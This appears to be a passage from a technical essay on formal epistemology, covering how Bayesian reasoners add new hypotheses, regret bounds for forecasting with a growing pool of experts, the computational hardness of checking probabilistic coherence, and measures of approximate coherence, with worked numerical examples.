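| Observations | Total penalty with θ = 1 | Total penalty with θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | 1.257 | 0.917 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.424 | 1.595 |

A larger reserve of credence is more accurate when discoveries of new kinds are common, and a smaller one is more accurate when they are rare. Anyone choosing between them in advance therefore needs evidence, or a prior opinion, about how often such discoveries happen.

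## Adding new hypotheses while data arrive

In many inquiries, people know the possible observations from the start and later add only new explanations. For example, a coin lands heads or tails, however many theories people devise about it. In this setting, a hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next outcome, based on the outcomes so far. All the hypotheses assign probabilities to the same outcomes, so we can score them on one scale, including those added later.

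### Old evidence and new theories

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She orders five dishes, and all test positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 for a careless one. Both are so low that she looks for another explanation, and it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

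The five results seem to be strong evidence of contamination, but she can't reach that conclusion by conditionalization, because she had no credence in contamination when the results came in and she can't learn them a second time. Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980. In one response, Daniel Garber argues that the person later learns that the new theory implies the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this assumes the theory was already under consideration, so we first need a way to add it.

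We also need to decide how much the old results should count as evidence for contamination. The inspector thought of it because of those results, so using them again to support it could be double counting.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways of reasoning with a catch-all that has no definite prior or likelihood, and then combine them.

In the "silent" version, people have credences only on the supposition that one of their explicit hypotheses is true. When a new hypothesis arrives, they give it any credence p between 0 and 1 and multiply each of their other credences by 1 − p. In the "vocal" version, symbols stand for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood in every calculation. A new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all's, as if it had been there before the data, and Bayes's theorem then applies to all the evidence. Most results contain these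 symbols, but the ratios between the probabilities of explicit hypotheses don't.

The same discovery is an expansion in the silent version and a refinement in the vocal one.

Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid in which people are silent while evidence comes in and vocal when a hypothesis arrives. For the inspector, it works as follows:

1. She starts with credence 1/2 in each kind of kitchen, supposing that one of the two hypotheses is true.
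2. After five positive tests, her credence that the kitchen is careless is about 0.9999997.
3. She thinks of contamination and decides that it deserved the same prior as the others, so each now has a prior of 1/3.
4. She applies Bayes's theorem to the five old results, which had probability 1 if the strips were contaminated. Her credence in contamination is now about 0.9997.

"Careless" is still 3.2 million times as probable as "careful", as reverse Bayesianism requires. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes a similar procedure, which the statistician Dennis Lindley called extending the conversation. A new model is scored on the existing data, and the ratios between the old models' probabilities stay the same.

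The result doesn't depend much on the prior of 1/3. If the inspector had given contamination a prior of only 1/1000, her credence in it would still be about 0.86. This seems reasonable, because she could have thought of contamination before ordering anything and could base the prior on how often strips are contaminated.

The same procedure is much less reasonable for a hypothesis tailored to the data. Suppose that after ten tosses of a coin, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce that sequence and will land heads next. The sequence had probability 1 on this hypothesis and 1/1024 if the coin is fair. If we retroactively assign a prior of 0.01 to the tailored hypothesis and 0.99 to a fair coin, the tailored hypothesis has a credence of 0.91 after the ten tosses.

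The mistake is in the prior. Someone who had set aside 0.01 for hypotheses of this kind in advance would have had to divide it among all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses. After the tosses, the one hypothesis that fit would have a credence of exactly 0.01, the same as the whole group had at the start. When people choose a prior after seeing the data, they can give the whole 0.01 to the one hypothesis that fits.

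### How convergence can fail

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if an ordinary Bayesian starts with a positive credence in the true hypothesis, their credences about future outcomes converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, ask whether open-minded Bayesians have the same guarantee once the true hypothesis has arrived. They do if there is a limit on how many new hypotheses will ever arrive, because after the last arrival they are ordinary Bayesians. If false hypotheses can keep arriving forever, the guarantee fails.

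In the silent version, suppose a process produces a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1. New hypotheses keep arriving, each giving probability 1 to the next outcome being 0, and the reasoner gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.2 on arrival. The reasoner's credence that the next outcome will be 0 is then at least 0.2 infinitely often, so it can't converge to 0.1.

One might expect the hybrid version to do better if the catch-all has a definite prior, because newcomers then have to share a limited reserve. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that it can still fail. Here is a version of their counterexample with simple numbers. A coin is fair, and the reasoner gives that hypothesis a prior of 1/2 from the start. The newcomers get priors of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which together use up the other half. Each newcomer

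- gives probability 1 to all the tosses before its arrival,
- gives probability 0.9 to heads on the next toss, and
- treats the coin as fair after that.

Suppose the first newcomer arrives after five tosses. Its prior times its likelihood is 1/4, while the same product for the fair-coin hypothesis is 1/2 × 1/32 = 1/64. The newcomer therefore gets a credence of 16/17, and the forecast for heads jumps to about 0.88. Later newcomers have smaller priors, but longer intervals between arrivals can offset this, because each toss in the interval cuts the likelihood of every other hypothesis by about half. If the second newcomer arrives six tosses after the first, the third seven tosses after the second, and so on, the forecast for heads rises above 0.8 at every arrival. It never settles at 0.5, even though the reasoner had the true hypothesis from the start and never lowered its original prior.

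The philosopher John Earman worried that theories that arrive late would get too little of the catch-all's prior to compete. In this example they get too much credence, because the reasoner treats each new theory as if it had perfectly predicted tosses that had already happened, even though those predictions never improved any forecast the reasoner made.

### Giving the newcomer no credit for the past

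Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair gives each new hypothesis the same likelihood on past data as the reasoner's own successive forecasts. If those forecasts gave the past outcomes a combined probability of 0.001, the new hypothesis also gets a likelihood of 0.001, however well it would have fitted them. Old evidence then neither raises nor lowers the reasoner's credence in the new hypothesis. The reasoner still takes the hypothesis's prior from a catch-all that has a definite numerical prior.

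To see why this works, let τ₀ be the catch-all's original prior and τᵢ what remains after the i-th newcomer. That newcomer enters with credence (τᵢ₋₁ − τᵢ)/(1 − τᵢ), so the reasoner multiplies each older credence by (1 − τᵢ₋₁)/(1 − τᵢ). When we multiply these factors together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

(1 − τ₀)/(1 − τₙ) ≥ 1 − τ₀

Together, the new hypotheses can therefore dilute the original ones by only a limited amount. In the coin example, τ₀ is 1/2 and the new hypotheses start with credences of 1/3, 1/7, 1/15 and so on. The forecasts for heads when the first three are added are about 0.63, 0.56 and 0.53. For any sequence of tosses, the probability implied by the reasoner's successive forecasts is at least half the sequence's probability under the fair-coin hypothesis. This bound is enough for convergence by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

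The new guarantee is narrower than the ordinary one. It covers forecasts of the next outcome, and Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open whether it extends to all future events. It also concerns only forecasts, so it doesn't ensure that the reasoner identifies the true hypothesis. Convergence can still fail on a set of sequences with total probability 0, and that set can depend on which hypotheses arrive and how much credence they get.

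The repair also excludes some old evidence that should count. If the inspector adds the contamination hypothesis with credence 1/3 and gives it no credit for the first five tests, her credence in it rises to 0.71 after one more positive test and 0.93 after two. Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector wouldn't order more dishes, and she seems right not to. Ignoring old evidence is sensible when we can't tell whether someone tailored a hypothesis to the data, but it discards useful information when we know that nobody did.

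### Forecasting with a growing pool

Sterkenburg and de Heide took their repair from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning. A forecaster combines the forecasts of several "experts", which can be people, programs or hypotheses. The forecaster tries to limit regret, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of a given expert. The results hold even if no expert is right and the outcomes have no true probabilities.

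Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, study experts who sometimes abstain. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, apply the idea to experts who arrive over time by treating each as abstaining until it arrives. While an expert is absent, they assign it the combined forecast, so it doesn't affect that forecast or the regret measured against that expert.

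The basic bound is easiest to derive for logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.9 for something that happens has a loss of 0.11, and a forecast of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Give the i-th hypothesis to arrive the starting weight

wᵢ = 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1)

These weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They sum to 1 over all the hypotheses that could ever arrive, so nobody needs to know in advance how many there will be.

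Let Qᵢ be the product of the probabilities that hypothesis i has given to the actual outcomes so far, using the combined forecasts for the period before it arrived. The next combined forecast is the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, with weights proportional to wᵢQᵢ, where wᵢ is hypothesis i's initial weight. Hypotheses that haven't arrived agree with this average by definition, so we can compute it from only those that have, which avoids circularity.

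At the start, every product is 1 and the weights sum to 1, so P = Σ wᵢQᵢ. If this equation holds before an outcome, the next combined forecast is Σ wᵢQᵢqᵢ/P, where qᵢ is the probability that hypothesis i gives to that outcome. Multiplying P by this forecast gives Σ wᵢQᵢqᵢ, so the equation still holds afterwards. Since none of the terms in the sum is negative, P is at least as large as any one of them:

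P ≥ wᵢQᵢ

Taking −ln of both sides gives

total loss of the combined forecasts ≤ total loss of hypothesis i + ln(i(i + 1))

The losses before hypothesis i arrived are the same on both sides, so they cancel. From its arrival on, the combined forecasts therefore lose at most ln(i(i + 1)) more than the hypothesis does, however long the sequence. Mourtada and Maillard give the general form of this bound, ln(1/wᵢ), for any weights wᵢ that sum to 1.

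| Order of arrival | Credence on arrival | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2nd | 1/4 | 1.79 |
| 10th | 1/100 | 4.70 |
| 100th | 1/10,000 | 9.22 |
| 1,000th | 1/1,000,000 | 13.82 |

Over a thousand forecasts, a regret of 4.70 is less than 0.005 per forecast. Late hypotheses start with very little credence, but the bound grows slowly with the order of arrival because a hypothesis that forecasts well gains credence exponentially.

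Adding a hypothesis leaves the ratios between the older credences unchanged. For example, the first hypothesis always gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the first three tosses are heads. A second hypothesis then arrives and gives heads 0.9. The starting weights of 1/2 and 1/6 become credences of 3/4 and 1/4, so the combined forecast is 0.6. After another head, the credences are 5/8 and 3/8. When a third hypothesis arrives, it gets 1/9 and the others fall to 5/9 and 3/9, which are still in the ratio 5 to 3. In general, the i-th arrival gets 1/i² and every older credence is multiplied by 1 − 1/i².

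The rule keeps these ratios even when a new idea should change them, as the surprise party did in Steele and Stefánsson's example. The bound still holds, because it depends only on the forecasts and not on whether the credences in the hypotheses are reasonable.

Similar bounds hold for other scores. For squared error on a yes-or-no question, Chernov and Vovk's method for combining forecasts halves the bound, so the tenth arrival's is 2.35. Mourtada and Maillard show that the weights need not sum to 1 and that the forecaster can choose each hypothesis's weight when it arrives. If all the weights are equal, the bound is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses so far. After a thousand arrivals, it is 6.91 for every hypothesis, including the most recent. This is better for late arrivals, but the bound for early ones grows without limit. Newcomers can also eventually reduce the early hypotheses'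 share of the total weight by any factor, so Sterkenburg and de Heide's proof of convergence no longer applies.

*Computable universal online learning* (2025) adds experts from an infinite list to an active pool in stages and bounds the expected regret for each expert once it has joined. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) combines temperature forecasts when some are missing by replacing each missing forecast with the weighted average of those available.

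The basic bound compares the combined forecasts with one hypothesis at a time, which is less useful if different hypotheses are best in different periods. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) reviews a method for that case. With a fixed pool of K experts and T rounds, the method's regret relative to the best sequence of experts with m switches is of order m ln(KT) for losses such as log loss. Mourtada and Maillard extend such results to growing pools.

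### A relative guarantee

Like accuracy dominance, the regret bound holds whatever happens. But it guarantees only that the combined forecasts are never much worse than those of any hypothesis added so far. If all of those hypotheses forecast badly, the combined forecasts may be bad too.

Forecasts that dominance permits can still violate the bound. For any method of forecasting a given number of tosses, the probabilities of all possible series sum to 1. If one method gives some series a higher probability than a second method does, it must give another series a lower one, so under logarithmic loss no method dominates any other. Someone who forecasts 0.5 forever and ignores every new hypothesis is therefore undominated. But suppose the tenth hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the coin keeps landing heads. After ten tosses, this person's loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by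 5.9, which is already above the bound of 4.70, and the gap keeps growing.

The bound shows that this person could have followed a policy that limited their regret relative to every new hypothesis, without foreseeing any of them. It doesn't show that they are irrational, since they might have had good reason to ignore the hypothesis. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, meet a related standard that compares them with betting strategies.

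The policy also allows a kind of incoherence over time. In the example with three heads, the reasoner started with only the first hypothesis, so their original credence in a fourth head, conditional on three heads, was 0.5. After three heads, their forecast was 0.6 because they had added the second hypothesis. This violates conditionalization, though each forecast is coherent when the reasoner makes it.

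### New outcomes and new questions

The bound requires every hypothesis to give a probability to whatever happens. Suppose one of the inspector's strips turns blue, which she had never considered possible. All her hypotheses divided their probability between "positive" and "negative", so each gave blue a probability of 0 and now has an infinite loss. The combined forecast does too, and the bound becomes uninformative. Wenmackers and Romeijn set such cases aside, noting that changes in the possible outcomes are generally more radical than changes in theory.

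One could first ask whether the next outcome will be of a new kind and, if not, which known outcome it will be. The existing hypotheses could abstain from the first question, and one could use a rule like De Morgan's to answer it. But someone would have to think to ask that question before the strip turned blue.

The inspector's old hypotheses may not answer a new question, such as whether the restaurant's customers will fall ill. Chernov and Vovk's method allows hypotheses to abstain, and the bound then covers each hypothesis only on the questions it addresses. If none of them addresses the new question, the combined forecast can be anything. The method also does not ensure that forecasts for different questions are coherent. If different hypotheses address each question, the inspector could forecast a probability of 0.8 that at least one customer will fall ill and 0.9 that at least two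 will, even though the second implies the first.

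## Approximate coherence for reasoners with limited computation

The food inspector gave a probability of 0.8 that at least one customer will fall ill and 0.9 that at least two will. This mistake is easy to correct because the second proposition obviously implies the first. The task is much harder when there are dozens of propositions and the logical relations between them are not obvious. Full coherence requires a person's credences to respect all those relations, including ones that nobody has worked out. It also requires the person to be certain of every logical truth on their agenda, however complicated, which is called logical omniscience.

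### The cost of checking

Checking coherence takes only a moment when there are few propositions. For example, someone with credence 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B must have credence of at least 0.5 in "A and not-B" to be coherent, so they can't have credence 0.6 in its negation, "not-A or B".

*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies the general problem of deciding whether credences are coherent. Each instance consists of m clauses built from n basic propositions, and a probability for each clause. A clause joins basic propositions or their negations with "or". The credences are coherent exactly when some probability distribution over the 2^n possible combinations of truth and falsehood gives every clause its stated probability.

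Checking whether probabilities assigned to m propositions built from n atomic sentences are coherent is an NP-complete problem. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. A proof of coherence can be short because, if any probability distribution over the 2^n combinations of truth values matches the assigned probabilities, some matching distribution gives positive probability to at most m + 1 combinations. The problem is "complete" because every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for checking coherence in every case would therefore solve all of them quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

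The result holds even if no clause has more than two parts. This is surprising because it is easy to tell whether such clauses can all be true together. The proof uses a graph-colouring problem, recast here as exam timetabling. A school has three exam slots, and some pairs of exams clash because a student is taking both. For each exam and each slot, someone has credence 1/3 that the exam is in that slot. They are certain that no exam is in two slots and that no two clashing exams share a slot.

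These credences are coherent if and only if a timetable without clashes exists. If they are coherent, every combination with positive probability puts each exam in exactly one slot and avoids all clashes, so it is such a timetable. If one such timetable exists, moving every exam on by one slot gives a second, and moving them on again gives a third. Assigning each of the three a probability of 1/3 produces the required credences. With 20 exams, there are about 3.5 billion ways to place them in the slots.

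Checking small groups of propositions for coherence does not show that the whole set is coherent. For example, if four exams all clash with one another, a person's credences about any three of them can be coherent even though their credences about all four are not.

NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, and many agendas are easier. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that a fast method exists if each clause has at most two parts and the links between basic propositions never form a loop. Two propositions are linked if they appear in the same clause.

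### Worlds the reasoner has not ruled out

Suppose a logic student has credence 0.7 in Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, and 0.3 in its negation. The law is true at every logically possible world, so the student's Brier score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 at all of them. Credences of 1 and 0 would score 0 at all of them, so they dominate the student's.

The student, however, can't yet rule out that the law is false. If we add a world where it is false, the student scores 0.98 there and someone certain of the law scores 2. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are now a weighted average of the world-points, so the finite theorem implies that no other credences dominate them.

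In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed that Dutch book arguments should count every world that is possible for the person at the time. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops this idea for accuracy arguments. Hacking later identified these worlds with the ones compatible with what the person knows. Pettigrew instead includes every world that the person has not ruled out by perception, reasoning or any other means, so his theory doesn't have to assume that people have knowledge or beliefs as well as credences.

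Pettigrew counts these worlds because he thinks rationality means doing the best one can with limited resources, as judged from one's own limited perspective. Someone who doesn't know that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man may take seriously a world where only one of them was a protégé of the civil rights organizer Ella Baker. Such a world is impossible, but calling the person irrational would be harsh. Pettigrew thinks we should be equally lenient about ignorance of logical facts.

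The resulting norm, Personal Probabilism, requires credences to be a weighted average of the worlds the person has not ruled out. Suppose the agenda contains the sentences A, B and C, where C is in fact the disjunction "A or B".

| What the person has ruled out | Worlds left | What the norm requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Nothing: any credences from 0 to 1 are allowed |
| Worlds where C and "A or B" differ | 4 | C is at least as credible as A and as B, and no more credible than their sum |
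| Also worlds where A and B are both true | 3 | The credence in C equals the sum of the credences in A and B |

Logical learning makes more credences dominated by removing worlds. Expansion has the opposite effect, because it adds worlds.

Sinan Dogramaci worries that a norm like this is empty, since any logical truth might seem false to somebody. Pettigrew replies that the norm still constrains each individual. Under it, nobody has to be certain of a logical truth merely because it is one, but a logic teacher who has often proved a formula must be certain of it, even if a lapse leaves them with a credence of 0.5.

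Another objection is that a proposition might be true at every world a person has left without the person realizing it, so the problem returns in a new form. Pettigrew thinks this can't happen, because the person must have ruled out every world where the proposition is false. This reply is weaker if people rule out worlds in large batches. Suppose someone learns of the exam clashes one by one, and learning of each clash rules out every world where those two exams share a slot. If French and physics share a slot in all the remaining timetables, the norm requires the person to be certain that they do, but discovering this could take a very long search. Pettigrew could deny that learning of a clash rules out every world that violates it, but he would then need to explain which worlds it does rule out. He deliberately leaves open how reasoning excludes worlds.

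In Haim Gaifman's 2004 account, a person reasons at any moment with a restricted stock of sentences, and their credences have to respect only the logical relations they can establish within it. Pettigrew sees no need to assume that all of a person's reasoning at a time takes place in one impoverished language. Another difficulty is that a credence can become unacceptable merely because the stock has grown. If the only short proof of a theorem uses a lemma outside the stock, a credence of 0.7 in the theorem may be acceptable. Adding the lemma can make the same credence unacceptable, even if the person has not noticed that the lemma is relevant.

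In a 2026 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz objects to using impossible worlds at all. He gives the example of a chess player who fails to see that a move allows an easy checkmate. The player does not seem to give any credence to an impossible situation in which the move is safe. It is hard even to say what that situation would be like, for example whether the opponent's bishop would be unable to move. Schwarz thinks the player had the information needed to see the checkmate but failed to access it. He finds fragmentation models, which go back to David Lewis (1982), more promising. These models divide a person's beliefs into fragments, so that information in one may be unavailable when the person is using another.

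The objection is persuasive about chess, but we still have to score the student's 0.7. If we score it only at logically possible worlds, certainty dominates it, whatever explains the student's doubt.

### Learning logic and deciding whether to bother

Pettigrew recommends superconditioning when a person makes a logical discovery. The person's old credences must be a weighted average of the worlds they had not yet ruled out. To update, they drop the weights of the worlds they have now excluded and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1.

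In his example, someone knows that C means "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. These credences correspond to weights of 2/12 on both A and B being true, 1/12 on only A, 6/12 on only B and 3/12 on neither. The person then learns from a truth table that A and B can't both be true. Dropping the first weight leaves a total of 10/12, and dividing by that total gives new credences of 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in C. No other weights match the old credences, so superconditioning allows only these new ones.

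The rule often leaves more freedom. Suppose someone doesn't yet know what C means and has credences of 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.4 in C. Many sets of weights on the eight worlds produce these credences. When the person learns that C means "A or B", their new credence in C could be 0.44 with one set of weights or 0.57 with another.

The argument for superconditioning is Pettigrew and Briggs's dominance-over-time argument. Greaves and Wallace's expected-accuracy argument doesn't apply, because the person has no credences in the individual worlds. Awareness growth raises a very similar difficulty.

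Personal Probabilism seems to reward laziness, since a person who never reasons never rules anything out. Following Hacking, Pettigrew answers with a theorem by I. J. Good, which implies that people who will use what they learn to make a decision should seek any information whose expected benefit outweighs the burden of getting it.

For example, the student can accept or decline a bet that wins $10 if Peirce's law is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting now has an expected value of 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $10 = $4. If the student completes the truth table first, they will accept only if the law is true, so the expected value rises to 0.7 × $10 = $7. They should therefore do the work if it costs them less than $3. Accuracy can also justify the effort. By the student's own credences, completing the truth table lowers their expected Brier score from 0.42 to 0, but we would need an exchange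 rate between accuracy and effort to say how much work that improvement is worth.

This explains why it is worse for a professor to be unsure of a simple law than for a beginner, since the professor can check it with almost no effort. It also explains why an ideal reasoner, for whom reasoning takes no effort, should know all of logic but need not know every empirical fact. A person's credences may be compatible with many sets of weights on worlds, and Pettigrew holds that reasoning is obligatory only if it is worth the effort on all of them. Deciding whether a calculation is worthwhile also takes effort, and someone who first had to compute the expected benefit of every calculation would never start one.

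### Measuring distance from coherence

We could instead keep the logically possible worlds as the standard and ask how close people come to meeting it. In 1996, Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe can cut a perfect cylinder, but the specification is useful because parts closer to it work better. For the comparison to hold, we need a measure of distance from coherence and a reason to think that being closer is better.

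Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel provided both in 2017. They measure a credence function's incoherence by its divergence from the nearest coherent function, where the inaccuracy score determines which divergence is used. For the Brier score, the divergence is squared distance. The table shows this measure for credences in A and not-A.

| Credences in A and not-A | Incoherence | Brier score if A is true | Brier score if A is false |
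|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3, 0.8 | 0.005 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

If someone has credence 0.6 in both A and not-A, lowering both to 0.55 improves their accuracy whether or not A is true, although they are still incoherent. Moving instead to 0.3 in A and 0.7 in not-A makes them perfectly coherent but nearly doubles their inaccuracy score if A is true.

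De Bona and Staffel proved that the first kind of move, any part of the way along the straight line from an incoherent function to its nearest coherent function, reduces the function's incoherence and also its inaccuracy at every world. Their result assumes that the score is continuous, strictly proper, additive and convex. Convexity means that the score of a weighted average of two credence functions is never higher than the same weighted average of their scores. The part about accuracy follows from the finite theorem, which implies that the nearest coherent function has a lower score than the original at every world. Any average of the two scores that gives the lower one some weight is therefore also lower than the original score, and by convexity the intermediate function's score can't exceed that average.

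The measure of incoherence needs to match the measure of inaccuracy. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.6 in both A and not-A. If we measured distance from coherence by adding up absolute differences, the coherent pairs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) would be equally close to these credences. But moving to (0.6, 0.4) would raise the Brier score from 0.52 to 0.72 if A is false.

The theorem covers only moves along one path, so it doesn't show that (0.55, 0.55) is better than a more incoherent pair such as (0.3, 0.9). The second pair has an incoherence of 0.02, but it is much more accurate if A is false, with a score of 0.10.

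Giacomo Molinari showed how to interpret every such comparison in terms of accuracy. The incoherence of a credence function f equals the largest improvement in accuracy that some rival guarantees at every world. For the Brier score, the Pythagorean inequality shows that the nearest coherent function g guarantees an improvement of at least the squared distance between f and g. No rival h can guarantee more, because g is a weighted average of the worlds, and averaging the improvement from f to h with the same weights gives the squared distance from f to g minus the squared distance from h to g.

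The person at (0.6, 0.6) is therefore missing a guaranteed improvement of 0.02, and the person at (0.55, 0.55) is missing only 0.005. Molinari shows that greater coherence is better in general if and only if it is better to miss out on a smaller guaranteed gain in accuracy. That premise has some appeal, because it seems worse to turn down a guaranteed $90 than a guaranteed $1. But someone who turned down $90 may still end up richer than someone who turned down $1, if they started with better options. Likewise, we can compare how much each person could improve without learning which of them is more accurate now.

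Moving closer to coherence can also reduce a person's guaranteed betting losses. Someone with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A will pay up to $1.20 for two bets that return only $1 between them, and so can lose 20 cents for certain. With credences of 0.55 in each, the guaranteed loss is at most 10 cents. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek explains Staffel's argument that there is always some small move towards coherence that both increases accuracy and reduces this vulnerability. Konek thinks the practical half of the argument needs a small amendment, because credences should also be good guides to action.

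New evidence can undo the progress. Boris Babic (2021) shows that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person more incoherent or less, depending on what they observe. Suppose someone has the following credences:

| | A | Not-A | Credence in E or not-E itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| With E | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| With not-E | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The credences in the first row are slightly incoherent, because 0.3 + 0.3 is more than 0.5. Over all six propositions, the person's incoherence is about 0.004. If they learn E and divide by 0.5, their credences in A and not-A both become 0.6, and the incoherence rises to 0.02. If they learn not-E, their credences become 0.4 and 0.6, which are coherent. Babic concludes that judgements about which incoherent people are more rational depend too much on luck.

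This is a good reason not to measure how well a person reasons by their incoherence on a given day, but it doesn't affect the guaranteed gain from a correction on that day. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) consider how an incoherent person should plan to update. They note that conditionalization is not defined for incoherent starting credences, and extend one of the main betting arguments for conditionalization to incoherent people.

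### When nobody can find the better credences

A person must find the nearest coherent function before they can move towards it. Any method that always found it could also check coherence, because a credence function is coherent exactly when it is its own nearest coherent function. Finding the nearest coherent function is therefore at least as hard, in general, as the problem Georgakopoulos and colleagues studied. De Bona and Staffel's theorem guarantees that an improvement exists, but a reasoner with limited computation may be unable to find it.

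Knowing that one is incoherent does not help much without also knowing whether one's credences are too high or too low. Lowering the credences in A and not-A by 0.05 each improves (0.6, 0.6), but it makes (0.4, 0.4) worse whether or not A is true, raising the inaccuracy score from 0.52 to 0.545.

A reasoner can, however, easily become coherent by ignoring the evidence. Anyone can label each basic proposition true or false at random, work out the truth-values of the clauses, and adopt credences of 1 and 0 to match. These credences are coherent and therefore undominated, but they are usually terrible. A limited reasoner should therefore not put coherence above everything else. It would be foolish to replace thousands of well-informed but slightly incoherent credences with coherent guesses.

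Credences that are dominated only by ones nobody can compute are still flawed, because the dominating credences would be more accurate whether or not anyone can find them. But this is a poor reason to criticize the person. Carr argues that only available options count, and a credence function that would take a thousand years to calculate is not available in any useful sense.

Incoherence is also less dangerous in practice than the standard Dutch book argument implies. To exploit an incoherent person, someone must first find a combination of bets that guarantees a profit. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) considers fair bets on unproved mathematical statements and models arbitrage by traders with limited computation. A person betting against such traders may never lose money through an inconsistency that takes a long calculation to find.

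The criticism is much stronger when a correction takes little computation. The inspector needs only a moment to see that at least two illnesses imply at least one, so limited computation does not excuse leaving her forecasts at 0.8 and 0.9.

### Connecting separate parts of the agenda

A sensible policy for a limited reasoner is to look for incoherence in small groups of propositions and repair any they find. But in the earlier example, repairing two credences about Eliot's novels created a conflict with a third, which raises the worry that such repairs could do more harm than good or repeat in an endless cycle.

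Molinari's result rules this out if each repair dominates the credences it replaces. If a repair guarantees an improvement of at least 0.08 on the whole agenda, and a further change would guarantee another t, then making both changes guarantees at least 0.08 + t. The original incoherence must therefore have been at least 0.08 more than what remains. In the Eliot example, the original credences were 0.8 in "more than seven", 0.95 in "more than six" and 0.55 in "more than five". Changing the last two to 0.75 lowers total incoherence from about 0.082 to 0.002, despite the new conflict.

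Repairs that only produce local coherence have no such guarantee. Suppose a person changes their credences in A and not-A from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.7). This removes the conflict between the two, but if the person also has credence 0.6 in a proposition equivalent to A and 0.4 in that proposition's negation, total incoherence rises from 0.03 to 0.09.

Discovering a logical connection between propositions can reveal that credences which seemed fine separately are incoherent together. Suppose someone has credences of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in not-A, and of 0.4 in B and 0.6 in not-B. They then prove that A implies B. Their credence in A should not exceed their credence in B, and the nearest coherent credences are 0.6 in both A and B, with 0.4 in each negation.

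| What is true | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| B only | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| Neither | 1.60 | 1.44 |

The person's incoherence was 0.16 all along by De Bona and Staffel's measure, because no logically possible world makes A true and B false. Under Pettigrew's standard, their credences were undominated until they found the proof. Both standards imply the same next step, but the person is excused for not taking it earlier only under Pettigrew's.

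Earlier repairs to the separate parts still help after the person discovers the connection. If they had started with 0.9 and 0.3 in A and not-A, and 0.5 and 0.7 in B and not-B, correcting each pair separately would have given them their present credences and improved their total score by 0.04 at every world. The discovery only removes worlds, so the improvement holds at all those that remain. An expansion could add a world where the old repair made the score worse.

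Even if all the old credences are coherent, finding a suitable credence for a new proposition can be hard. The old credences may allow a range of values, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues note that finding the ends of that range reduces to checking coherence. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that Ann will come to a party, and the same credence for Ben and for Cal. This person is certain that exactly one of Ann and Ben will come, and that exactly one of Ben and Cal will. The new proposition is that exactly one of Ann and Cal will come. Its only coherent credence is 0, because Ann and Cal must either both come or both stay away. Someone who considered only the credences about Ann and Cal could miss this, since those two alone would allow a credence of 0.9.

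In the original agenda, the links run from Ann to Ben to Cal, so the fast method for loop-free links applies. The new proposition closes the loop. A loop of three people is still easy to check, but large agendas can contain many long loops that checking small groups of propositions won't reveal. Local repair fails for the four clashing exams because a person who checks them three at a time will never find anything to correct, even though their credences about all four are incoherent.

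## Logical induction and coherence in the limit

We could still expect a reasoner who can't find all their incoherences today to remove them eventually. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into an exact standard and describes a program that meets it. The program assigns credences to the sentences of a mathematical language and revises them each day as new proofs arrive. On any given day its credences are incoherent, but they become coherent in the limit. They also come to reflect patterns among mathematical truths, often long before anyone could prove the individual cases.

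### Prices, proofs and traders

Each day, a deductive process gives the program a finite list of proved sentences, and it never withdraws any. For example, the list for day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

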